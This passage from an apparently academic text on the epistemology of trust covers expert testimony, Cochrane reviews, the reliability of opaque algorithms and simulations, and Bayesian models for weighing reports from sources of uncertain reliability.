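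Even if the review was correct, its findings might not apply to the policy. Hawes, Sow and Kiviat (2007), in *Is there a role for abstinence only programmes for HIV prevention*, connected the review to the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, whose funds could pay for abstinence-only programmes but not for instruction in using condoms. The plan worked mostly in poorer countries, but all of the review's 13 trials were American. Underhill and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply beyond young Americans, though they cited a separate review that had reached a similar conclusion about low-income countries. The medical publisher Duodecim, in *Abstinence-only programs for HIV infection prevention in high-income countries*, downgraded the evidence because the trial populations were so alike and participants had probably misreported their behaviour.

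The senator may also want to know what else the money could buy. Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007), in *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries*, used the same methods to study programmes that promote both abstinence and condoms. In the Cochrane version of the abstinence-only review, they still asked for more trials directly comparing the two kinds of programme.

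She can raise all these points without reopening the review. To reopen it, she would need specific evidence, such as proof that the reviewers had missed or misread an important trial. They had already included one in which participants in an abstinence-only programme were less likely to report recent sex. That trial followed 839 participants for two months, while six other trials with 2,615 participants found no significant effect on the same outcome. Another small, short trial with a favourable result would therefore change little, but a large one with several years of follow-up would be a good reason to redo the review.

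A statistician could also question how much the reviewers inferred from the trials. A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect a modest one. Reviewers often deal with this by combining the trials statistically in a meta-analysis, but Underhill and colleagues could not, because data were missing and the programmes differed too much. Their evidence is therefore better for ruling out a large benefit than a small one.

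### How a method earns its standing

The commenter doubted that the review was a proper black box even among scientists, because he thought of it as a meta-analysis and that method was not yet well established. But the Cochrane version contains no meta-analysis, so its standing has to come from the other procedures.

In *Modeling the invention of a new inference rule* (2018), Schneider and Jackson call methods of this sort "warranting devices", meaning a rule for drawing conclusions from a certain kind of data, plus whatever assures people that the rule is dependable. Their main examples are the randomised trial and the Cochrane review. Before methods like Cochrane's became common, an expert would read the studies and write up her judgement, and readers trusted the review about as much as they trusted her. Cochrane's rules are meant to deal with the obvious objections in advance.

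| Objection | What Cochrane asks of reviewers |
|---|---|
| They picked the studies that suited them. | Search several sources, report the exact search terms and explain every exclusion. |
| They changed the plan after seeing the results. | Get other experts to approve the plan first. |
| They were harder on studies they disliked. | Judge every study by the same criteria. |
| Somebody paid for the answer. | Take no money from companies with an interest in the result, and declare any interests of their own. |
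| The studies were poor to begin with. | Grade the strength of the evidence as a whole. |

Some of these rules depend on extensive work by other people. In 1994, researchers found that searching only MEDLINE, a large index of medical papers, would miss about half the available trials. Many of the missing trials were in the index but not marked as trials. Cochrane's members went through journals page by page and helped build a separate register of trials. Volunteers now help sort new records for it. If three volunteers agree about a record, their decision stands; otherwise, a more experienced person decides. This system was over 99% accurate when measured against the judgements of Cochrane's own experts.

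A senator who suspects that the search was incomplete therefore has to say what else the reviewers should have looked for. This is reasonable, because she can give the published search terms to a librarian and ask them to repeat the search. However, a thorough search does not improve the quality of the trials it finds.

There is less evidence that such methods make conclusions more accurate. In 1980, Harris Cooper and Robert Rosenthal gave qualified reviewers a set of studies and asked some to review it in the customary way and others to use meta-analysis. Those who used meta-analysis were less likely to find the evidence inconclusive, but that difference alone doesn't show which group was right. Schneider and Jackson observe that people often invent warranting devices for questions that no other method can answer, which leaves nothing to check the answers against. The standing of such a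 device comes largely from the criticism it has survived, and surviving criticism is weak support unless capable critics have tried to find the device's faults.

Randomised trials faced such criticism too. In the 1950s the statistician Austin Bradford Hill was still arguing to doctors that controlled experiments were a better guide than their own experience with patients. A doctor who watches a patient recover does not see what would have happened without the treatment. Hill also faced the objection that experimenting on patients was unethical, and replied that finding out which treatments work was one of medicine's ethical duties. Researchers who run trials today rarely have to defend the method.

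People who use a method may have to defend it again if someone finds a fault in it. Unlike a mistake in one review, such a fault casts doubt on every conclusion reached with the method. Better methods can also replace it. Many researchers now trust a systematic review more than even the best single trial, and Cochrane may withdraw an old review whose procedures no longer meet current standards.

People outside a field sometimes force such changes. Jackson (2017), in *Naturally Occurring Argument*, recalls that in the 1980s AIDS activists successfully challenged health scientists over whether drug trials needed placebos. The Bush administration's challenge to scientists over which kinds of sex education were worth studying failed, though it changed what they studied for a few years. Jackson argues that trusting institutions like these is rational only if people can hold them to account, which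 requires the institutions to answer questions about their conduct and conclusions.

Cochrane's standards are still in dispute. Jackson (2026), in *A Normative Pragmatic Inquiry into the Volatility of Norms in Argumentation*, studied a debate over a Cochrane review in the controversy about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) and found that the norms of argument were unexpectedly volatile. When Cochrane expelled a member of its governing board in 2018, his supporters stressed rigour and the elimination of bias in judging reviews, while the board majority's side used a broader range of criteria. Outsiders who accept a review because it comes from Cochrane may not know that its members disagree about what makes a review good.

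### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton gives a general form, or scheme, for arguments that rely on an expert's word:

- E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- So A is true.

The conclusion is provisional. Walton lists six critical questions for the scheme, and the senator can ask each of them about her opponent's use of the abstinence review.

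1. *How credible is E as an expert?* The authors worked at a research centre in Oxford that specialises in evaluating programmes like these. Since the review followed Cochrane's methods, the senator can also ask how good those methods are.
2. *Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?* They are experts on whether a programme reduces the risk of HIV, but have no special authority on what the government ought to fund.
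3. *What did E assert that implies A?* They concluded that the programmes appeared neither to reduce nor to increase risk among the participants. This supports premise 1 for young Americans, provided that what participants reported is a good enough guide to risk.
4. *Is E personally reliable?* The senator can look for financial interests and for a history of careless or dishonest work.
5. *Is A consistent with what other experts assert?* The review of low-income countries points the same way. The two versions of the abstinence-only review count as one opinion, though, because the same three people wrote both.
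6. *Is E's assertion based on evidence?* It is based on 13 randomised or nearly randomised trials. Whether those trials are good enough is a further question, and one that the senator may not be able to answer.

Suppose instead that the senator has only a one-line message from a named panel of scientists, saying that abstinence-only programmes do not work. She could still answer the questions about expertise, field and reliability by finding out about the panel, and the one about consistency by asking other experts. She could answer the third question only in part, since "do not work" might refer to HIV, pregnancy or abstinence itself. For the sixth, she would have only the panel's word that it had any evidence. If the panel were also anonymous, she could not answer the questions about expertise and reliability either.

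The third question is easy to neglect even when the full report is public. In 2012, Demicheli and colleagues published a Cochrane review of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *The Guardian* cited it as part of "extremely strong" evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism, and mentioned 54 studies and 14.7 million children. Only ten of those studies looked at autism, and the reviewers rated none of the ten as having a low risk of bias. They found no significant association but did not call the evidence extremely strong. *The Guardian* also cited other sources and may have been right about the evidence as a whole, but a reader who trusted Cochrane would have thought the review made a stronger claim than it did.

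The six questions give the senator no measure of how much to lower her confidence when an answer is unsatisfactory. Bayesian versions of the questions are meant to provide one.

### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

Walton's scheme assumes that an expert's assertion is some evidence for a claim. Mizrahi thinks that nobody has justified this assumption. In *Why arguments from expert opinion are weak arguments* (2013), he argues that a step from "an expert says that *p*" to "*p*" is strong only if the expert's saying so makes *p* significantly more likely. He then cites research that, he says, shows experts are only slightly more accurate than chance and much less accurate than decision procedures, such as a formula that combines a few measurements. In a 2018 paper, he considers whether experts might deserve trust because they avoid the biases that mislead other people, and finds that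 they are prone to much the same ones.

Schneider and Jackson cite Mizrahi as someone trying to overturn an established rule of inference. He is reopening a very old black box, the rule that one should trust experts unless there is a reason not to.

One reply to Mizrahi is that he generalises from the wrong tasks. Experts do badly at long-range political forecasts, where they rarely get quick, clear feedback on their mistakes, but this is little evidence of how well an engineer can judge whether a beam will hold. Performance can vary greatly even within one profession. The radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second did far better on images that contained cancer than on older images from women who developed it only later. Someone who saw only their scores on the older images would think radiologists could hardly read mammograms. Mizrahi could fairly answer that his argument is about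 judgement under uncertainty, where people most want an expert, but his conclusion would then be narrower than his title.

Another reply is that he makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a layperson answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time, an expert 70% and a formula 80%. Anyone who has the formula should use it. Someone without it does much better by asking the expert than by guessing, so the formula's success does not make the expert's word worthless. Experts also design most such formulas, and a layperson who can't assess one has to take it on their authority.

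These replies show that Mizrahi's conclusion is too general, but they don't show that an expert's word is good evidence on any particular question. For that, one needs to know how often such experts are right about such questions. His argument does little to weaken the abstinence review, which followed a procedure designed to limit the influence of the reviewers' judgement. It would do more to weaken the testimony of a health official who told the senator's committee, from long experience, that the programmes work.

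## Relying on computers whose workings cannot be followed

The formulas Mizrahi prefers to experts combine a few measurements and are short enough to work through by hand. Nobody can do this with a simulation of an epidemic, or with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. Scientists and doctors rely on both. Philosophers disagree about whether these users need some understanding of how a program reached its answer, or only evidence that it usually gets such answers right.

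### Opaque to one person or to everyone

Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in 2004 and repeated the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process", so the same program can be opaque to one person and not to another. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek imagine someone writing a program that only prints "hello world". If she already knows how the processor and the rest of the hardware work, she can justify every step. Most people can't do this, but they could learn to.

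Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all its relevant elements. Training doesn't help in that case. A computer can carry out a billion steps in about a second, and a person who checked one step per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to check them all. The computer may also discard its intermediate results before anyone could read them.

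Julian Newman thinks that opacity is mostly a symptom of bad engineering, since programmers can find and fix errors in software they have divided into clear modules. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working on another.

Humphreys wrote the 2009 paper in reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations were new as technology but raised no new philosophical problem (Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). Hardwig's physics paper supports them, since many of its 99 authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that Humphreys saw the resemblance but thought the two kinds of opacity had different sources. Somebody in a research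 team understands each part of the work, whereas nobody has looked at most of the steps in a large simulation. Frigg and Reiss seem right about a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the result, since she is in much the same position either way. The difference matters more when the result is wrong and she wants to ask someone why.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to humans, and argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They call their view computational reliabilism. Its main principle is:

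If a person's belief in *p* results from *m*, then her belief in *p* is justified,

where *p* is a claim about the results of a computer simulation and *m* is a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted the principle from Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

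On Goldman's original view, a person can be justified without knowing the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, because it doesn't explain why scientists bother to test their simulations. They require a scientist who relies on a test to have reasons to think the test is reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by placing people at random, and its results are worthless if the random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

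They name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results fit the world closely enough for the intended use. A weather program could pass verification and fail validation if its equations left out mountains.

The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One followed simulated individuals, while the other divided the population into groups connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the epidemic affected 5% to 10% more of the population in the second, which the modellers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement on timing is some evidence that it doesn't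 result from the peculiarities of either model. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake there could have shifted both peaks together.

The other two sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field may fail in another. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, yet they say it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. This is awkward for the theory, because scientists must rely on a weak source where a stronger one is unavailable.

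*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". One of its examples is BenevolentAI, a program that searched medical data and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, testing, sound data, handling of errors | It used a search method with a good record on this kind of problem. |
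| Computer-based scientific practice | Whether experts have built accepted concepts and theories into the program | It drew on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and trials | Other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted this limit. |

Durán thinks that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with scientific knowledge. The researchers who warned about baricitinib found a danger that BenevolentAI's users had missed, although the program drew on a good deal of medical knowledge.

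### Looking inside instead

The rival view is that justification requires transparency. As Durán defines this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. LIME is one tool for showing the path. It builds a simple model of how a complicated program behaves on inputs similar to a given case. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

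Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, object that the explaining tool may be wrong or biased too. Checking it with another tool raises the same worry about that one, and so on. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that only transparency can justify belief, but it doesn't favour computational reliabilism, because Durán and Formanek's own chain of reasons has no stated end either. Both sides eventually have to rely on a method people accept because it has worked before.

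Looking inside can also reveal mistakes that an accuracy score misses. LIME's developers deliberately trained a program to tell huskies from wolves using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to look for snow. It would have scored well on similar photographs, but LIME's explanations showed which part of the picture the program was using.

### The face classifier

Durán's main example against relying on accuracy alone is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used over 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features such as the curve of the mouth. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

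Durán gives the network's accuracy as 0.9540 and says that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. But the 0.9540 measures how well the network separates the two groups, like the scores in the half-second mammogram test. If one picked a photograph at random from each group, the network would rate the "criminal" one as more likely to be criminal about 95% of the time. The share of faces it labels correctly depends on where its users set the cut-off, and can be lower.

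Durán argues that Wu and Zhang have no justification for calling anyone a criminal based on their network's output, however accurate the network is. Ptolemy's astronomy also made accurate predictions while getting the motion of the planets wrong. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contains no theory of either. Durán adds that transparency would not help, because the features that produced a label can't also justify believing it.

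A simpler explanation is that the test was bad. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that in the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seem to be smiling slightly and the criminals frowning. The network may have detected expressions, or some other difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken or chosen.

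Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such problems. They took account of lighting, angle and clothing, and retrained the network after assigning the labels at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not memorised the photographs. But shuffling the labels breaks any link they have to the person's expression as well as to the shape of the face, so accuracy would have fallen whichever of the two the network had been using.

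Even a fair test on these photographs would be a poor guide to how well the network would work for the police. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of each group, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have committed a serious crime. It will flag 95 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of the people it flags will be guilty.

If Wu and Zhang had taken new photographs of everyone in the same room with the same expression, and the network had still scored 0.95, it would have learned to predict convictions. If police and juries are more suspicious of certain faces, people with those faces will have more convictions even if they commit no more crimes. A program could then predict convictions very well without being any good at identifying who commits crimes.

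This may also explain why Durán seems to contradict himself. In his chapter he treats the classifier as unreliable, while Durán and Pozzi say in the same year that one can call it reliable but cannot trust its outputs. The classifier could be reliable at identifying which pile a photograph came from and unreliable at identifying criminals. The example shows why Durán wants more than an accuracy score, since somebody has to know about policing to notice that researchers tested the classifier on the wrong question. But it doesn't show that accuracy is insufficient when researchers have measured it on the right one.

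### Rare but grave errors

In a recorded 2020 talk, Humphreys raised a different problem for reliabilism. A program that is nearly always right can still occasionally make an error so serious that people should stop regarding it as a source of knowledge. A simple reliabilist considers only the program's success rate, which one such error hardly changes.

Durán uses the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its engineers reused a navigation module that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, a velocity value overflowed the 16-bit number the module used to store it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

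Durán's reply depends on the kind of error. If a grave error might be a fluke, one should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't come back, it was probably bad luck, and the program can keep its good standing. If it does come back, something is wrong with the evidence that made the program seem reliable. Durán distinguishes three such cases:

- The evidence held only in certain conditions. A face-recognition program that worked before the pandemic may fail when people wear masks. Its users should suspend their confidence until the masks come off or someone improves the program.
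- The evidence was of the wrong kind, as with the face classifier. Its users should look for better indicators and give up the old ones.
- Some necessary evidence was missing. NarxCare, a program that rates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán would let doctors and researchers debate such outputs and overrule them.

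This is sensible advice for repairing a program after a disaster, but it is less useful for deciding whether to launch the rocket. Durán concedes that rerunning isn't always possible and puts Ariane 5 among the cases with the wrong kind of evidence, which the engineers discovered when the rocket exploded. Rerunning is also a weak test, because most ordinary programs give the same output for the same input. Nearly all of their grave errors will recur, so rerunning will rarely give us reason to excuse one as bad luck.

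Humphreys's objection also fails to separate two reasons for caring about grave errors, which are the harm they do and the evidence they give about the program. As with the biopsy, the harm bears mainly on whether to act. To see how errors can be evidence, suppose two face-matching programs each make one mistake in a thousand. The first confuses identical twins, and the second confuses a young man with an old woman. The second mistake is better evidence that the program isn't comparing faces in the way its users assumed, and that its record may not carry over to new photographs. A reliabilist can consistently accept this, because reliability concerns how a program tends to behave, and a single strange error can be evidence of that.

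### The person at the screen

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that Durán and Formanek are wrong to look for reliability in the computer alone. Computational reliabilism is about what people are justified in believing, and a belief also depends on how someone reads the output. Suppose a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A new user may conclude that there is certainly a door. One of the robot's developers, who knows how such systems go wrong, will be more cautious. So the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

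Their main case is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map currently shows radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may also contain other sources, and gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who doesn't know these limits could read a correct map and walk into danger. Durán acknowledges that the relevant process includes the setting in which people use the algorithm, but as Schmidt and Blatt point out, he doesn't develop the idea. The idea matters for testing because a developer who publishes only the computer's error rate has not measured how often trained officers end up with true beliefs.

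Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable should rise with the moral stakes. The rule for deciding on a biopsy shows how steeply it could rise for an officer whose map marks a room as safe. If entering a contaminated room is 20 times as bad as checking it by other means, the map has to be right more than 95% of the time before she should rely on it. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the map has to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

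This calculation is about how to act, but Schmidt and Blatt make the stronger claim that high stakes can also affect whether a belief is justified. They use the well-known example of a woman who believes her bank will be open on Saturday. People tend to say she knows this if little depends on it, but if a mistake would be disastrous, they tend to say she doesn't know until she has checked. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that their claim is controversial. A philosopher who disagrees can say the officer is justified in believing the room is safe but should still check it, so the disagreement doesn't change what she should do.

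An officer can rarely assess the robot herself, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for her. The certifiers would need a "construction model" listing the main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers foresee. This requirement brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without. The officer would also be relying on other people, as Hardwig would have expected.

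### Nobody to answer for the machine

Following Hardwig and others, Koskinen holds that scientists who work together must trust each other, and that this trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, as when a colleague fakes her data. A broken thermometer only disappoints the people who relied on it. Scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand because somebody else understands it and can answer for how it works. Koskinen objects that no such person exists if the instrument is essentially opaque.

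Koskinen thinks that computational reliabilism describes current scientific practice well but doesn't address this problem, since Durán and Formanek never discuss who is responsible. She also considers whether a scientist and her instrument could together form one larger agent that others could trust. On one version, the scientist must be able to notice when something goes wrong. She will notice if an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but she may miss an equally serious mistake that looks plausible. On another version, she can rely on the instrument without monitoring it, just as people rely on memory. Koskinen replies that a hunch or a memory isn't sufficient justification in science. Scientists have to give reasons that others can examine, and they may be unable to do so when they rely on an opaque program.

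Koskinen's argument seems to ask too much of the responsible person. A drug company can answer for a medicine without knowing exactly how it works, as long as it can say which trials it ran, which side effects it found and why it chose the dose. The builders of a neural network can answer similar questions about their data, their tests and the uses they warn against. She could reply that a network may make trade-offs that nobody chose or knows about, such as missing more cancers in one group of patients to reduce false alarms in another. Although nobody can answer for such a trade-off in advance, a person can still be responsible for looking for it.

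### Machines as witnesses and authorities

Koskinen assumes that a machine can't itself be a proper object of trust. Durán and Pozzi survey the dispute about this. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some "extra factor", such as the other party's goodwill or commitment, and a program seems unable to have either. Margit Sutrop argues that people who say they trust an AI system really trust its designers. Philip Nickel holds that people trust a system when they give it discretion over a decision, but that its designers are responsible for meeting the resulting expectations.

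Some computer systems answer in sentences, and whether those answers count as testimony may affect how much evidence a user needs before accepting them. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that present language models have beliefs in the full sense. If they are right, and testifying means expressing a belief or giving one's word, a chatbot's answer is closer to an instrument reading. Burge holds that people may accept what others tell them without evidence that the speakers are reliable. If that entitlement covers only testimony from people, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug needs evidence that it is usually right about drugs. On Fricker's view, she would need positive grounds for trusting a human speaker as well.

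A machine might be an authority even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), considers the objection that authorities intentionally pass on their beliefs to laypeople, which such a machine could not do. He doesn't think this rules out artificial authorities. Raz's argument for preemption supports him, since it depends only on how often the source and the listener are right, not on whether the source believes its answers.

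Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, though a person who uses a system skilfully may form an expert together with it. Their view fits Lackey's model of the expert as an adviser who should be able to explain and answer questions. A chatbot can produce an explanation whenever asked, but only experiments can show whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

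### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Doctors often have to choose between accuracy and explanation, and Alex John London argues that they should usually care more about accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can still fail. London would rather have careful evidence that a system works for a particular task than an explanation of how it works.

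Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on opaque models for high-stakes decisions in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She recommends interpretable models, which people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin denies that these are generally less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and previous diagnoses. She also objects to using an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards, because an explanation that doesn't match the model perfectly will sometimes mislead people, and one that does could be used in place of the model.

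Rich Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia project in 2015 that is a hard case for London's view. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. The records showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A program that sent them home would have taken away the treatment that made its prediction correct. The researchers noticed the pattern because it appeared as a readable rule in one of their models. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody had spotted.

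London could answer that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Predicting who survived under existing care is different from predicting who would survive at home, and a trial in which doctors acted on the program's advice would have exposed the difference. Durán similarly argues that the doctors' assumptions about the care patients would receive differed from those built into the program. But such a trial could have killed some of the patients with asthma, while reading the rule put no one at risk. Even so, a readable model is safer only if someone reads it who knows enough to recognize a dangerous rule, which in this case took medical knowledge.

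If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, a hospital can simply use the readable one. Rudin thinks readable models are this accurate much more often than people assume, but equal accuracy is harder to achieve with scans, where the data are millions of pixels and even a radiologist can't always say what looked wrong. Suppose 60 of the women screened have cancer, and an opaque program finds 54 of the cancers while a readable one finds 51, with the same number of false alarms. To justify using the readable program, the hospital would need reason to think that being able to follow it would prevent at least as much harm as missing three more cancers would cause.

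## Probability models of unexplained reports

A hospital that has tested an opaque screening program knows how often the program flags women who have cancer (its hit rate) and how often it flags women who don't (its false-alarm rate). If the hospital also knows how common cancer is among these women, it can calculate the probability that a flagged woman has cancer without knowing how the program works. It does so with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence.

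Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 women referred to a clinic have cancer. The program flags 90 of them, and it also flags 180 of the 900 women without cancer. Of the 270 women it flags, 90 have cancer, so a flagged woman has a one in three chance of having it. In symbols,

Pr(claim | report) = *hp* / (*hp* + (1 − *h*)*q*),

where *h* is the probability of the claim before the report (here 0.1), *p* is the hit rate (0.9) and *q* is the false-alarm rate (0.2).

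The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds of cancer are 1 to 9. The program is 4.5 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as a woman without it, so a flag multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 1 to 2. This multiplier, *p*/*q*, is the likelihood ratio. A program that flagged everyone would have a perfect hit rate but a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags would not change the odds.

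When several sources report and their errors are independent, the listener multiplies the odds once for each report. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives a general formula for any number of positive and negative reports from equally good sources. An all-clear from this program divides the odds by eight, because 10% of women with cancer get one and 80% of the others do. If two such programs flagged a woman and a third did not, her probability of cancer would be about 22%. That is lower than after a single flag, because an all-clear from a program that rarely misses a cancer is stronger evidence than a flag.

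A source may also report evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself, as a radiologist does when she describes what the images show. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that the listener then has to allow for two kinds of error. Suppose a suspicious mass appears on the images of 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. Seeing the mass oneself would multiply the odds of cancer by 8. If the radiologist describes the images correctly 95% of the time, her report of a mass multiplies the odds by only 5.5. Even if she were always correct, her report could not multiply them by more than 8, because she can only pass on what the images show.

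### A source that either knows or guesses

A journalist who phones a stranger in a ministry to ask whether the minister will resign this week doesn't know how often the stranger is right. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model for such cases in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is either reliable and always gives the true answer, or unreliable and answers at random. The journalist doesn't know which kind she is talking to, so she learns something from the answer about the source as well as about the minister.

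Suppose she gives the resignation a probability of 0.1, gives the source a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and assumes that an unreliable source says yes half the time. Imagine 400 weeks like this one, with a new stranger each week.

- In 40 weeks the minister resigns. The 20 reliable sources all say yes, and so do 10 of the 20 who are guessing.
- In 360 weeks he stays. The 180 reliable sources all say no, but 90 of the 180 who are guessing say yes.

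The journalist hears a yes in 120 weeks. The minister resigns in 30 of them, so a yes raises the probability of a resignation to 0.25. The source is reliable in only 20 of the 120, so a yes also lowers the probability that the source is reliable, to 0.17. This probability falls because most sources who predict something so improbable are guessing.

If she then phones other strangers who have no contact with the first, and they also say yes, each yes triples the odds of a resignation.

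| Number of yeses | Resignation, independent sources | Each source reliable | Resignation, if later sources copy the first | First source reliable, if the others copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The second and third strangers' agreement restores the first one's credibility, though she has learned nothing else about him. But if they were only repeating what he told them at lunch, their calls change neither probability.

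These figures depend heavily on how often unreliable sources say yes. If they say yes 90% of the time, perhaps because they enjoy gossip, one yes raises the probability of resignation only to 0.19. If they say yes 10% of the time, one yes raises it to 0.55. Agreement on an odd detail is so persuasive because two people who are guessing may easily both say that the minister will resign, but will hardly ever both say that he will resign on Thursday to run a vineyard.

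In this model, a yes increases trust in a source only if the claim was already more probable than a yes from a source answering at random. The journalist thought a resignation had a probability of 0.1 and a random yes a probability of 0.5, so her trust fell.

Real sources don't answer at random, and good ones make mistakes. Haenni and Hartmann stress that such a model represents what the listener knows about a source, which may be very little, and not how the source works. So "answers at random" means only that the journalist has no idea how a bad source arrives at an answer. The assumption that a reliable source never errs is harder to defend. If the first stranger says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday about the same week, the model implies that he was guessing both times, although a well-informed person might have misspoken.

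### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

The journalist lowered her opinion of the stranger because he had told her something she found unlikely, though she hadn't checked anything he said. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, in contrast to outcome-based updating, which relies on the source's track record. In their example, Anna believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that they do. It seems reasonable for Anna to think less of the acquaintance and also, if she had thought him highly reliable, to become slightly less sure about vaccines.

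The danger is clearest when two listeners start with different beliefs. Suppose that the journalist's editor had heard rumours and already gave the resignation a probability of 0.9. After the stranger tells the editor yes as well, the editor is 96% sure of the resignation, and the editor's probability that the stranger is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.64. The journalist's has fallen to 0.17. The stranger then tells them both that the budget will be late, which neither has a view on. If they expect him to be as reliable about budgets as about resignations, the editor will be 82% sure that he is right and the journalist 58% sure. Their different starting beliefs about the minister have led them to disagree about the budget, although neither has any record of how often the stranger is right.

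People come to trust those who share their opinions, and then treat what those people say as further evidence. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Someone who starts with a false belief will place less trust in the sources that could correct it.

A listener can sometimes judge a source by what it says. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has very good reason to trust the doctor less, whereas the journalist's 0.1 was little more than a guess. If a listener has good evidence for her prior opinion, a report that conflicts with it is also good evidence against the source. If she doesn't, she needs to check the source on questions whose answers she can find out.

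### Do listeners gain by revising their trust?

Erik Olsson's model (2011) allows for many degrees of reliability. A source may be right any proportion of the time, from never to always, and the listener spreads her belief over all these possibilities. If *M* is the average of that spread and *h* is her probability for the claim, then after a yes the probability becomes

*Mh* / (*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*)).

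This is Bayes' rule with *M* as the hit rate and 1 − *M* as the false-alarm rate. If the journalist's average estimate of *M* starts at 0.75, one yes raises the probability of the resignation from 0.1 to 0.25, as before. Her average for *M* then falls because the answer surprised her, by an amount that depends on how widely she had spread her belief about *M*.

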